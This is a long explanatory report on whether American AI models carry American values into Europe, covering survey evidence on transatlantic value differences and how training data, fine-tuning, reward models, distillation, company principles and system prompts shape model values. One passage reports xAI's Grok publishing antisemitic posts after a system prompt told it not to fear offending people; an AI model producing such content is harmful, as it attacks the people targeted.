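# Whether American AI Models Carry American Values into Europe

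## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat. American companies make most of the best-known models, and people in Europe use them to write letters, look things up and ask for advice. In April 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told The New York Times that AI models shape how people understand the world, and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. His remarks imply that Europeans who rely on an American model will gradually absorb some American values from it.

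Mensch sells an alternative to American AI. In the same interview, reported by Hogg (2025) in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, he said that it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe needed a champion such as Mistral. He had founded the company a year earlier with two other French researchers, and it makes Le Chat and the models underneath it. Independence from American suppliers has always been part of its pitch. In an interview for Rojas (2025), *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*, Mensch argued that customers gain from choosing "local players", and not only in the long run.

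The pitch has since become more valuable. Mistral raised €3 billion, some of it American, in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026) said "sovereign AI" had become a commercial argument for the company as well as a political one. After Washington cut off access to a leading American model, Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, judged the company's offer more appealing than ever, though Mistral still relied on American technology. Mensch may still be right, but his word alone is weak evidence given his company's commercial interest in the claim.

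Mensch's argument has also changed. Speaking to students in January 2026, he put the influence of AI systems at ten times that of social networks, and warned that two owners of the world's "information portals" would have "excessive power to control thought". *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (École Polytechnique, 2026), which reports the talk, cites no study for the factor of ten. The worry about two owners is also a different one, because they would have too much power whatever their values were. By October 2026, when he published the essay "Build or surrender", his case was largely about money and control. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his points about the €260 billion a year that Europe pays American cloud and software firms, and about the freedom of whoever owns a closed model to set its price and permitted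 uses.

### Who else makes the claim, and who doubts it

A month before the interview, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government body whose members included Mensch, had published a version of the same idea in *AI* (2024). It argued that AI models, unlike multiplication tables, are not the same for everyone, because they pick up the cultural references in their training text. Asked who made the first airplane flight, a French person will name Clément Ader and an American will name the Wright brothers, but according to the commission, ChatGPT named the Wright brothers in both countries. The commission blamed the training text, which was 93% English for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

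It is a good example of a cultural reference, but not of a value. A model could give the American account of early aviation and still match French opinion on religion or the welfare state. The commission's advice was also milder than Mensch's later slogan. It recommended that France use AI from anywhere while building up its own, rather than wait for European tools.

Three members of the French parliament's technology assessment office went further that November. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) warned that an industry under "Anglo-Saxon" domination could strongly reinforce American cultural hegemony, until people everywhere think with the same cultural references without knowing it. They wanted models "as sovereign as possible", with training data from France's own heritage. They infer how people will think directly from who owns the industry, which is a large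 inference.

In a television interview before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged people to download Mistral's Le Chat instead of ChatGPT, as Worldcrunch recounts. Le Chat reached a million downloads within two weeks of its release that month. In his summit speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron asked European companies to "buy European", arguing that Americans, Chinese and Indians also prefer a good product made at home. He promised that France would go on developing "the values that are ours" in a passage about copyright, human creativity and the protection of children. That promise concerns how France means to use AI, and is little evidence of what is inside an American model. Macron had industrial reasons as well. France had wanted to protect its "nugget" during the negotiations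 over the EU's AI Act, said Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think-tank Ifri.

In Brussels the argument has been economic. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, holds that Europe's gains lie in applying the most advanced models rather than building them. Constantin contrasts this position with Mensch's. One can accept or reject von der Leyen's position without taking a view on values.

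Researchers have made a more conditional version of the claim. The experiments in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) suggest that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values, despite an order from Beijing to align AI with "socialist core values". The paper argues that if English training text and American training methods are the cause, AI may become a new way to export American liberal norms. This supports Mensch's diagnosis but raises a problem for his remedy, because a French company that trains on similar text with similar methods could also export those norms.

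The philosopher Sami Biasoni, writing in Worldcrunch, thinks this has already happened. He asked Le Chat six questions, grouped under five criteria of what he calls "wokeism", and requested short, sincere answers. One answer affirmed that there is systemic oppression in France. Biasoni called this a very Anglo-Saxon notion and contrasted it with a 2021 poll in which fewer than 20% of French people subscribed to the theory of systemic racism. The poll and the question use different terms, and the test is too small and too loaded to settle anything, but the doubt behind it is fair. A European label guarantees neither European values nor a good product. A question to the government in the Assemblée nationale concerned a French system that was meant to "reflect European values" but left the market soon after its launch, having produced errors such as cows that lay eggs.

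### Four links

Mensch's remark sounds like one claim. To be true in the sense that would matter to a European government, it needs four:

1. American and European values differ.
2. The models hold values nearer to the American ones.
3. Those values show in ordinary use.
4. Users absorb them.

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for one link as evidence for the next. If a survey finds a wide gap between French and American views on religion, that establishes the first link for religion but doesn't show where a model's views would fall. They might be close to the American public's, close to the French public's, or more secular than either. In the last case, "American" would be the wrong word for them, even if the model was built in California.

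Even if a model answers survey questions as an average American would, its responses to everyday requests may not show the same leaning. Few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. They ask it to fix a spreadsheet or help word a difficult message to a sister. The leaning could have no effect on that message, or it could matter a great deal, for instance if the model keeps recommending frankness to people whose families prize tact. Finding out requires a study of everyday requests.

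The last step is absorption by users, who may ignore a model's advice, argue with it, or have agreed with it already. To show absorption, a researcher has to compare people who used the model with similar people who did not, and preferably question both groups again some weeks later. Users could also change in ways that have nothing to do with America, for example by all coming to write in the same bland style.

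The whole claim can be no more probable than its least probable link, and is usually less probable. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The claim could still be true in part, for example if every link held for religion but not for attitudes to work.

### What a model is, and what it means for one to have values

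A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives passages from a very large collection of text and predicts how each one continues. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The text is full of values, although nobody sets out to teach them at this stage. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease," which expresses approval of people who speak up for themselves. A model that learns to use the saying also learns something about when people think it fits.

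After pretraining, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. Human raters compare pairs of answers, developers write principles and sample replies, and further training pushes the model towards the preferred kind of response. People choose at this stage how the model should behave, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that they have often done so from a Western cultural perspective. "Western" includes Paris as well as San Francisco, so this observation does not fully support Mensch's claim that the values are American.

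In this report, an American model is one developed by an American company or institution, and a European model is one developed by a European developer. Neither term implies anything about a model's values, since that would assume an answer to the question being tested.

A value is a lasting belief about what is important or right, such as how much individual freedom, equality, religion or authority should matter. Values differ from factual beliefs and are more general than opinions on a particular policy, though the line between values and opinions is blurry. Two people can both value fairness and still disagree about same-sex adoption. In this report, a model "holds" a value if its answers show a pattern that reflects it, whether or not the model can believe anything. The most important answers are its default ones, given when the prompt names no country, persona or viewpoint. Value alignment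 is how closely a model's answers to value questions match those of a given human population.

### Why "country" stands in for "culture"

Nearly all the research compares models with countries, partly because it is convenient. The big surveys draw a separate sample in each country, so national averages are readily available, while nobody publishes a representative sample of "Catholic Europe" or "the urban middle class".

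Social scientists still disagree about whether nations are the right unit for comparing values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarizes both positions. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied a decade later that nations are still powerful cultural units, with more influence than demographic groups within a country or religions that cross borders.

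Wightman and colleagues then tried to separate the two influences for AI. They asked ten models from American, Chinese and French developers questions about values, and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of about 50,000 individual respondents, nearly all in Europe. Country of residence on its own accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in those scores, depending on the model. This was roughly as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. On a narrower set of questions about abstract personal values, country mattered much less for most models.

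Country is a usable but imperfect proxy for culture, and how imperfect depends on what one counts as a value. A French graduate and a French farm worker may differ considerably in how closely their values match those expressed in the same chatbot's answers.

### The surveys and the map

Three surveys supply most of the human answers used in the comparison. Two of them are the European Values Study, which began in 1981, and the World Values Survey, which grew out of it. They now share a large core of questions, so researchers can pool the answers. Pooling matters here because in the latest round the American answers come from the World Values Survey and the French ones from the European Values Study.

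The European Social Survey has run since 2002. Its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, covered 29 European countries and Israel. Respondents said how much each of 21 imaginary people, described in short portraits, was like them. This round is newer than the latest completed round of the World Values Survey, which dates from 2017 to 2022, and Wightman and colleagues think models are less likely to have memorized the European survey's questions and results. Because the European survey has no American respondents, it can show which Europeans a model resembles but cannot by itself show that the model resembles Americans more.

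Many studies summarize the World Values Survey with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised to place each country on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, as World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains. Respect for authority belongs at the traditional end. The second runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, which the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* describes as quality of life, trust and self-realization.

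A country's position comes from answers to ten questions. In one, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very), and a high national average moves the country towards the traditional end of the first axis. Inglehart and Welzel found the axes by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind answers that tend to rise and fall together. According to a page at the Swedish university KTH, the two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten questions.

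That figure describes only national averages, so it is compatible with Fischer and Schwartz's point that most disagreement about values is among people who live in the same country. The map also omits views that the ten questions don't cover, such as those on gun ownership or public health care, where one might expect Americans and Europeans to differ. It is attractive for AI research because anyone can put the same ten questions to a model and plot the result among the countries. The United States is closer to the traditional end of the first axis than most of western Europe is.

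## How American and European values differ

Americans and western Europeans disagree most clearly about the role of the state. In 2011 the Pew Research Center asked people whether it was more important that everyone be free to pursue their aims in life without state interference or that the state make sure nobody is in need. According to its report *The American-Western European Values Gap*, 58% of Americans chose freedom and 35% chose a guarantee against need. Most people in Spain (67%), France (64%), Germany (62%) and Britain (55%) chose the guarantee.

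Left and right disagree about this in both America and Europe, but around different midpoints. Three-quarters of American conservatives put freedom from the state first. About half of American liberals wanted the welfare guarantee, slightly fewer than the 57% on the French right and 56% on the German right who did.

Americans are also more likely than Europeans to believe that people control their own success. Pew Research Center reported that in 2014, 57% of Americans disagreed that forces outside our control pretty much determine success in life. That was a higher share than in any European country surveyed, though Britain's was similar. Pew also found that 73% of Americans thought hard work was very important for getting ahead, compared with a European median of 35%. These are partly beliefs about how the world works rather than values, but they probably help explain the answers about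 the state, since people who think anyone can succeed by working hard have less reason to want a state guarantee.

Americans are also more tolerant of offensive speech. In 2015, 77% said people should be allowed to make statements offensive to others' religious beliefs, a larger share than in any EU country in the survey. Fewer than half agreed in Poland, Germany and Italy. Americans are more religious, too. More than half thought a person must believe in God to be moral, compared with fewer than one in five people in Britain, Spain or France, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the real differences between Americans and Europeans*, a digest of Pew results.

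Americans and Europeans differ little on the basics of democracy. In the 2019 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Where Americans and Europeans agree*, which covered the United States and 14 EU countries, 93% of Americans called a fair judiciary very important, as did 90% of people in the median western European country. For equal rights between men and women, the figures were 91% and 90%. The two publics were also similarly cynical, with 27% and 29% believing that elected officials care what people like them think.

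### Which gaps are closing

Several of the gaps have narrowed, mostly because Americans changed. The table shows older results beside the latest comparable ones. The second row comes from the polling company Gallup, and the others from Pew.

| Question | Earlier | Latest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important in my life | 2015: US 53%, France 14% | 2023–24: US 38%, France 18% | Narrower |
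| Religion is important in my daily life | 2015: US 66% | 2025: US 49%; rich-country median 36% (2024) | Narrower |
| Society should accept homosexuality | 2002: US 51%, France 77%, Germany 83% | 2019: US 72%, western European median 86% | Narrower |
| A marriage is better when both partners work and share the housework | 2002: US 58% | 2019: US 68%, western European median 79% | Narrower |
| Outside forces determine success | 2014: US at most 43% | 2019: US 31%, western European median 53% | No sign of narrowing |
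| The state should guarantee that nobody is in need | 2011: US 35%, France 64% | No later comparison | Unknown |
| People may say things offensive to religious beliefs | 2015: US 77%, less in every EU country polled | No later comparison | Unknown |

The most striking change is in religion. The gap between France and the United States is 20 points in the latest figures, from Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025), about half of what it was in 2015. The older figures come from different surveys, so a few points of the change may be due to method, but the gap has almost certainly narrowed. Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World* (2025) ranks the American decline among the steepest ten-year falls in any country since 2007. It also finds that the gap between the United States and the median of the 38 mostly wealthy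 OECD countries is the smallest in Gallup's records.

Some European countries have secularized even faster. Gallup found that the share of people who call religion important fell by 28 percentage points in Greece, 23 in Italy and 22 in Poland, each over a decade ending in 2022 or 2023. Americans have therefore become more like people in the typical rich country, but they haven't necessarily caught up with Poles or Italians, who were also becoming less religious.

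In the 2011 survey, Americans under 30 divided almost evenly on the role of the state, with 47% choosing freedom and 46% a state guarantee, whereas about six in ten older Americans put freedom first. Pew Research Center found no such age difference in the four European countries. If those young Americans have kept their views, the transatlantic gap is now smaller, but they may equally have come to think like their parents.

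### Where the countries fall on the map

The Inglehart–Welzel map combines ten such questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reproduces their wording. Five make up the axis from traditional to secular values: the importance of God, whether abortion can be justified, national pride, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and which qualities children should learn at home. People who pick independence and determination for their children move their country towards the secular end, while those who pick religious faith and obedience move it towards the traditional end. The other five make up the axis from survival to self-expression and cover happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, and a choice among national goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting free speech.

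All five countries in the comparison below appear in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which pools the two surveys. Their approximate places on the 2023 map are as follows:

- **Sweden** is near the corner where secular and self-expression values are both strongest.
- **France** is clearly more secular than the United States and about as far along the self-expression axis.
- **The United States** leans well towards self-expression but sits near the middle between traditional and secular.
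- **Poland** is about as traditional as the United States, with weaker self-expression values.
- **Bulgaria** is more secular than the United States but lies towards the survival end.

The United States thus falls between two members of the European Union on the self-expression axis, and Sweden is much farther from Bulgaria than France is from the United States. The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the published maps are drawn by hand, so these distances are rough. *Values and religion in 2020*, an analysis on a personal website, gives a similar picture using the same surveys and somewhat different axes. It places the United States close to Italy, Sweden at the least religious and most "modern" extreme, and Canada apart from the United States, among the more secular western countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023)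 placed OpenAI models on the map, and all of them leaned towards self-expression.

Individual survey questions show the same spread within Europe. In 2019, Pew Research Center found that the share of people saying society should accept homosexuality was 86% in the median western European country, 72% in the United States and 46% in the median country of central and eastern Europe. The gap within the EU was 40 points, almost three times the gap between western Europe and the United States. Greeks were slightly more likely than Americans to call religion very important, at 50% against 47%. The division is not always between east and west. In results summarized by the World Economic Forum, three-quarters of Americans and 70% of Britons thought military force was sometimes necessary to maintain order in the world, but only half of Germans did.

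The map may also show the United States as more traditional than it now is, because its latest American answers date from 2017, before much of the religious decline that Gallup recorded. That decline does not show, however, that American values are moving steadily towards European ones. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries across several rounds of the World Values Survey and measured how straight each country's path was by dividing the direct distance between its first and last positions by the length of the route it took. Germany and Romania moved fairly steadily in one direction, and Russia hardly moved. The American path, based on surveys in 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017, showed neither steady movement nor a clear reversal.

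### France and the United States

Mensch spoke of French values, and France differs from the United States on three matters that the map's ten questions barely cover. A person or a model could match France's position on the map and still agree with the American view on all three.

Secularism is the best-known difference. France and the United States both separate church and state, but American law mainly protects religion from the government, while French *laïcité* also keeps religion out of public institutions. Since 1905 the French state has not recognized or funded any religion, apart from local exceptions such as Alsace-Moselle, and its employees may not display their religious affiliation at work. A 2004 law bans pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious symbols, including headscarves and large crosses, and a 2010 law bans people from hiding their faces in public. In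 the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from establishing a religion or prohibiting the free exercise of religion. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 when it sided with a public-school football coach who had prayed on the field after games, something a teacher in a French state school may not do at work.

Opinion differs in the same direction. About three in ten Americans think it is very important for their president to stand up for people who share their religious beliefs, compared with 11% of the French, according to Religion Unplugged's *US Has Low Levels Of 'Religious Nationalism,' But Its Impact Stands Out*. The figures come from a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 36 countries, carried out mainly in 2024, which found American religious nationalism low by world standards but unusual for a high-income country.

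France and the United States also disagree about whether to count people by race. The French constitution promises equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion", and the French census does not record race. A 1978 data-protection law prohibits collecting data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not classify people by race. French researchers often ask where someone's parents were born instead. The American census has recorded race since 1790, and federal agencies use the data to look for discrimination. Both sides appeal to equality. The French official view is that classifying people by race entrenches the idea of race, and the usual American reply is that nobody can correct an inequality without measuring it. American law has itself become more restrictive about racial categories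 since 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Public opinion on this is harder to compare. The poll Biasoni cited was about whether racism in France is systemic. Someone could believe it isn't and still want the state to collect the statistics, even if only to show that.

French and American law differ sharply on hate speech. Since 1972 France has punished public incitement to hatred or discrimination based on origin or religion, now with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Holocaust denial has been a crime there since 1990. In the United States, the government may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, a test the Supreme Court set in 1969. Most hateful speech does not meet this test and is legal.

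77% of Americans would permit statements that offend religious beliefs, but French law also allows such statements. France has no general law against blasphemy and has a long tradition of mocking the clergy. Speech about minorities matches the legal contrast between the United States and Europe more closely. Pew Research Center found Americans more willing than Europeans to permit offensive statements about minorities, as well as about religion.

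### Whether nations have values at all

These comparisons all use national figures, so the dispute over whether nations are the right unit matters here too. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared people's value priorities in three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only the importance people gave to conformity, roughly obeying rules and meeting expectations, appeared to be shared within countries and to differ between them.

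Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) replied in *On "Nationology"* that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to study. They compared a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its people towards a common centre. Welzel (2021) reports in *Nationology* that once the researchers averaged answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. When they plotted ethnic, religious and other groups from five large countries, the groups clustered by nation, and knowing someone's group added almost nothing to knowing their country.

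Both camps can be right about the numbers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the average importance of some value is 4 out of 10 in one country and 6 in another, and individual scores in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. Country then explains only about 14% of the variation among individuals. If one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country will give the higher score about 29% of the time. If we instead compare towns, each represented by the average of 100 randomly chosen residents, country explains about 94% of the variation, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

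Averaging by town is therefore weak evidence for the gravitational picture, because it shrinks differences between neighbours whether those differences are random noise or deep disagreements. The clustering of social groups is better evidence. The 2011 answers about the state fit the picture well, since the French right was more favourable to the guarantee than American liberals were. Religion in America fits it badly. Gallup reports that in 2021–2025 at least 55% of Republicans called religion very important in their lives, against 37% of Democrats. That gap of at least 18 points is about as large as the latest one between Americans and the French.

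Neither side gives much support to the phrase "European values". If Fischer and Schwartz are right, Americans share most of Europeans' values, and the disagreements are mostly between people in the same country. If Akaliyski and colleagues are right, there are French values and Polish values, but countries such as Sweden and Bulgaria differ too much for Europe to have a single set. The phrase makes most sense as a political commitment. The EU's founding treaty lists its values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Americans generally share these, and on a fair judiciary, Americans (93%) are closer to western Europeans (90%) than central and eastern Europeans (77%) are.

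## How values get into a language model

Values can enter a language model at nearly every stage of its development. Developers choose and filter the training text, pay people to write and rate answers, draw up principles, and add standing instructions once the model is in use. Some also train a new model on an older one's answers. If American models do hold American values, where those values entered determines whether a European company could keep them out.

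### The text

Most pretraining text comes from the open web, where English is the largest language, though estimates of its share vary widely. W3Techs (2026) found that 49.7% of websites whose language it could identify were in English, compared with about 6% each for German and Spanish. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages rather than websites and estimates that about 20% are in English, slightly more than in Chinese. Training datasets have had a higher share of English than either estimate. GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English and only 1.8% French. Common Crawl, which provides copies of the web that many developers start from, acknowledges that English is overrepresented and began a project in 2024 to find more material in other languages.

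Britons, Indians and Swedes also write in English, so a text's subject is a better clue than its language to whether it is American. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the published training collections of three models. About 5% of the pretraining documents were political, and many of those concerned American matters such as the federal government, gun laws and farming in California.

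Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, with ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining text. The models trained on these collections generally favoured a larger welfare state, a position closer to French and German public opinion than to American opinion in Pew's 2011 survey. So a model can learn from text largely about America without reproducing the views of the average American, who probably wrote little of it.

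Developers also discard a lot of text. To select good writing, they often use filters trained on sources such as Wikipedia, and these tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Filters for harmful content vary widely in how much they remove. In tests reported in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one list of banned words removed 1% to 4.2% of the mentions of named people, places and other entities, while methods that compared whole documents removed 11.2% to 44.6%.

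European developers also make value judgements about politics and property when they choose training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the Latvian company Tilde, in building its TildeOpen model, blocked web domains linked to Russian propaganda, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The developers of the French model Lucie dropped websites that had refused Common Crawl's web crawler, along with any that lacked the file in which a site states such refusals. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains this as an effort to respect the opt-outs in the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

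### What an early GPT-3 did to other countries' texts

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2022) tested whether GPT-3 preserved the values in laws, speeches and philosophical texts from several countries when it summarized them. The study used a version of the model that OpenAI made available to a few academics in 2021, before it had received much post-training from raters or written rules. Any slant in its summaries therefore came mostly from pretraining.

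The researchers ran each English text six times, using two stock prompts, one of which asked for a summary suitable for a second grader. They ran texts in other languages more often. One of the English texts was the statement of principles in Australia's 1996 firearms agreement, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. Four summaries kept that idea reasonably well. Another, which reads like an American gun-rights leaflet, predicted the confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill.

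A second text, from the French government, presented *laïcité* as a principle that unites the country and deserves defending. Only one of 12 summaries kept this framing. Others described a government worried about the rise of Islam, and one asserted that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France. Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to American culture wars and the security politics that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. That may be right, but the change could also reflect French politics, since French politicians have argued about *laïcité* and Islam in much the same terms for decades. Ten of 20 summaries of a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel defending the admission of refugees also shifted its values, and one called for limits on immigration. The source of that change is uncertain too, because many Germans were also calling for limits.

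The study has other weaknesses. The researchers picked texts whose values they expected to clash with American ones, and they judged the results by discussing them. GPT-3 also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American, so that distortion can't be a case of American values replacing foreign ones. It kept the values of a United Nations convention on women's rights in seven of eight summaries, although the United States has never ratified the convention. The firearms summary is good evidence that pretraining alone can make a model respond in recognizably American ways. It is much less certain how often GPT-3 did this, and the 2021 model no longer exists, so it can't be retested.

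### Example answers and human ratings

Post-training usually starts with the example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, which uses the raters' comparisons, comes next.

The example answers seem to matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a version of Meta's Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. A version trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, became no more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

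Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the model's stance much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express almost the same values, so a model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built pairs that did differ in values, preference training could shift the model's stance.

Post-training can also exaggerate imbalances in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions that majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Models trained on 70% Democratic answers typically sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time on the questions covered in training. The exaggeration largely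 disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. If nationality works the same way as party, a modest American majority among the example answers could become a larger one in the model's answers, but the experiment compared only groups of Americans.

It therefore matters who writes and rates the answers, but developers disclose little about these people. Johnson and colleagues cite an early OpenAI project in which 74% of the raters were US citizens. The project tried to bring GPT-3's answers into line with human-rights principles. A rater in Nairobi or Lyon still usually works from the company's instructions, so raters' nationality only partly explains which values the model learns.

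Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, all built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", it recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom", and one built on Gemma to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

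The new study found the pattern across all ten models. The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the pretrained models. In their own experiments, training on more ratings reduced the difference, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But a large gap remained in another team's reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs using a somewhat different method. Llama and Gemma are both American, so an American origin doesn't give a model one fixed set of values.

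### Learning from another model

Developers can save a great deal of money by training a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests distillation as one reason Chinese models lean toward American values, since the small model may absorb the larger one's values along with its skills.

Liu and colleagues used teacher models with a known leaning to train student models from several model families. The students picked up the leaning even though the training tasks contained no explicit opinion questions. Models trained on WildChat may be a milder example. Bhatia and colleagues think these models became neutral by copying GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position.

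A developer in Paris could remove every American website from its training text and still import American leanings by using an American model to write practice exercises. Checking those exercises for political content would not reliably catch the problem, because the material in the experiment contained none.

### The companies' written principles

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish long documents about how their models should behave. The companies use these documents in training, so they contain the most explicit value choices outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that greater intelligence won't tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make, and that people have to decide. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.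 That puts personal freedom ahead of public health, a ranking that would probably appeal to more Americans than Europeans.

Some rules are fixed, such as refusing to help with bombs, and these raise few transatlantic disagreements. Hate speech is harder because a single worldwide rule can easily be stricter than American law requires or looser than French law allows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises openness about significant changes to ChatGPT's behaviour, including those made because of local laws.

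On politics, OpenAI's default is an objective point of view, which users can override only with an explicit instruction. The *Model Spec* also says that when a controversial question arises within a particular culture, the model should concentrate on the views people usually discuss there and treat commonly accepted ones as the default. A model that followed this perfectly would start from the French debate when answering a question about headscarves in French schools.

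The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes a character more than it lists rules. It asks Claude to act so that people across the political spectrum see it as fair, to use neutral terms and generally to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also asks Claude to behave in ways that people with very different worldviews could accept, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. An earlier version, from 2023, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included principles about avoiding offence to non-Western audiences. Neither version treats France or Germany separately.

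What counts as neutral depends on what a society considers open to debate. Abortion is among the most divisive issues in American politics, while the French parliament voted overwhelmingly in 2024 to write the freedom to have an abortion into the constitution. A model that balances both sides for a French user may follow its principles exactly and still present the issue as it is argued in the United States.

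Few people outside the companies have had much say in these documents. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI says that anyone on its staff can propose changes. In 2025 it also asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge sample answers, and it revised some passages where they disagreed with the document. The sample was far too small to represent French or Polish opinion. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an experimental model. For its 2026 constitution, Anthropic sought comments from outside experts rather than the public.

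Written principles describe how a developer intends a model to behave, but the model may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec* and that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with it.

### The system prompt

A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts after the company had told it, among other things, not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI removed the instructions and apologized.

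OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally make its own products, such as ChatGPT, less objective. The promise doesn't cover the many other businesses that build services on OpenAI's models and write their own system messages. A French bank and a Texan church could use the same model and set quite different defaults for their users.

### Washington's rules and Brussels's

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning programmes meant to help underrepresented groups. Developers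 may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office then instructed agencies in December 2025 to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers that explain how a model works and what uses are acceptable. Under the order, a supplier can show that it is open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In practice, the order may therefore be more of a disclosure rule than its title suggests.

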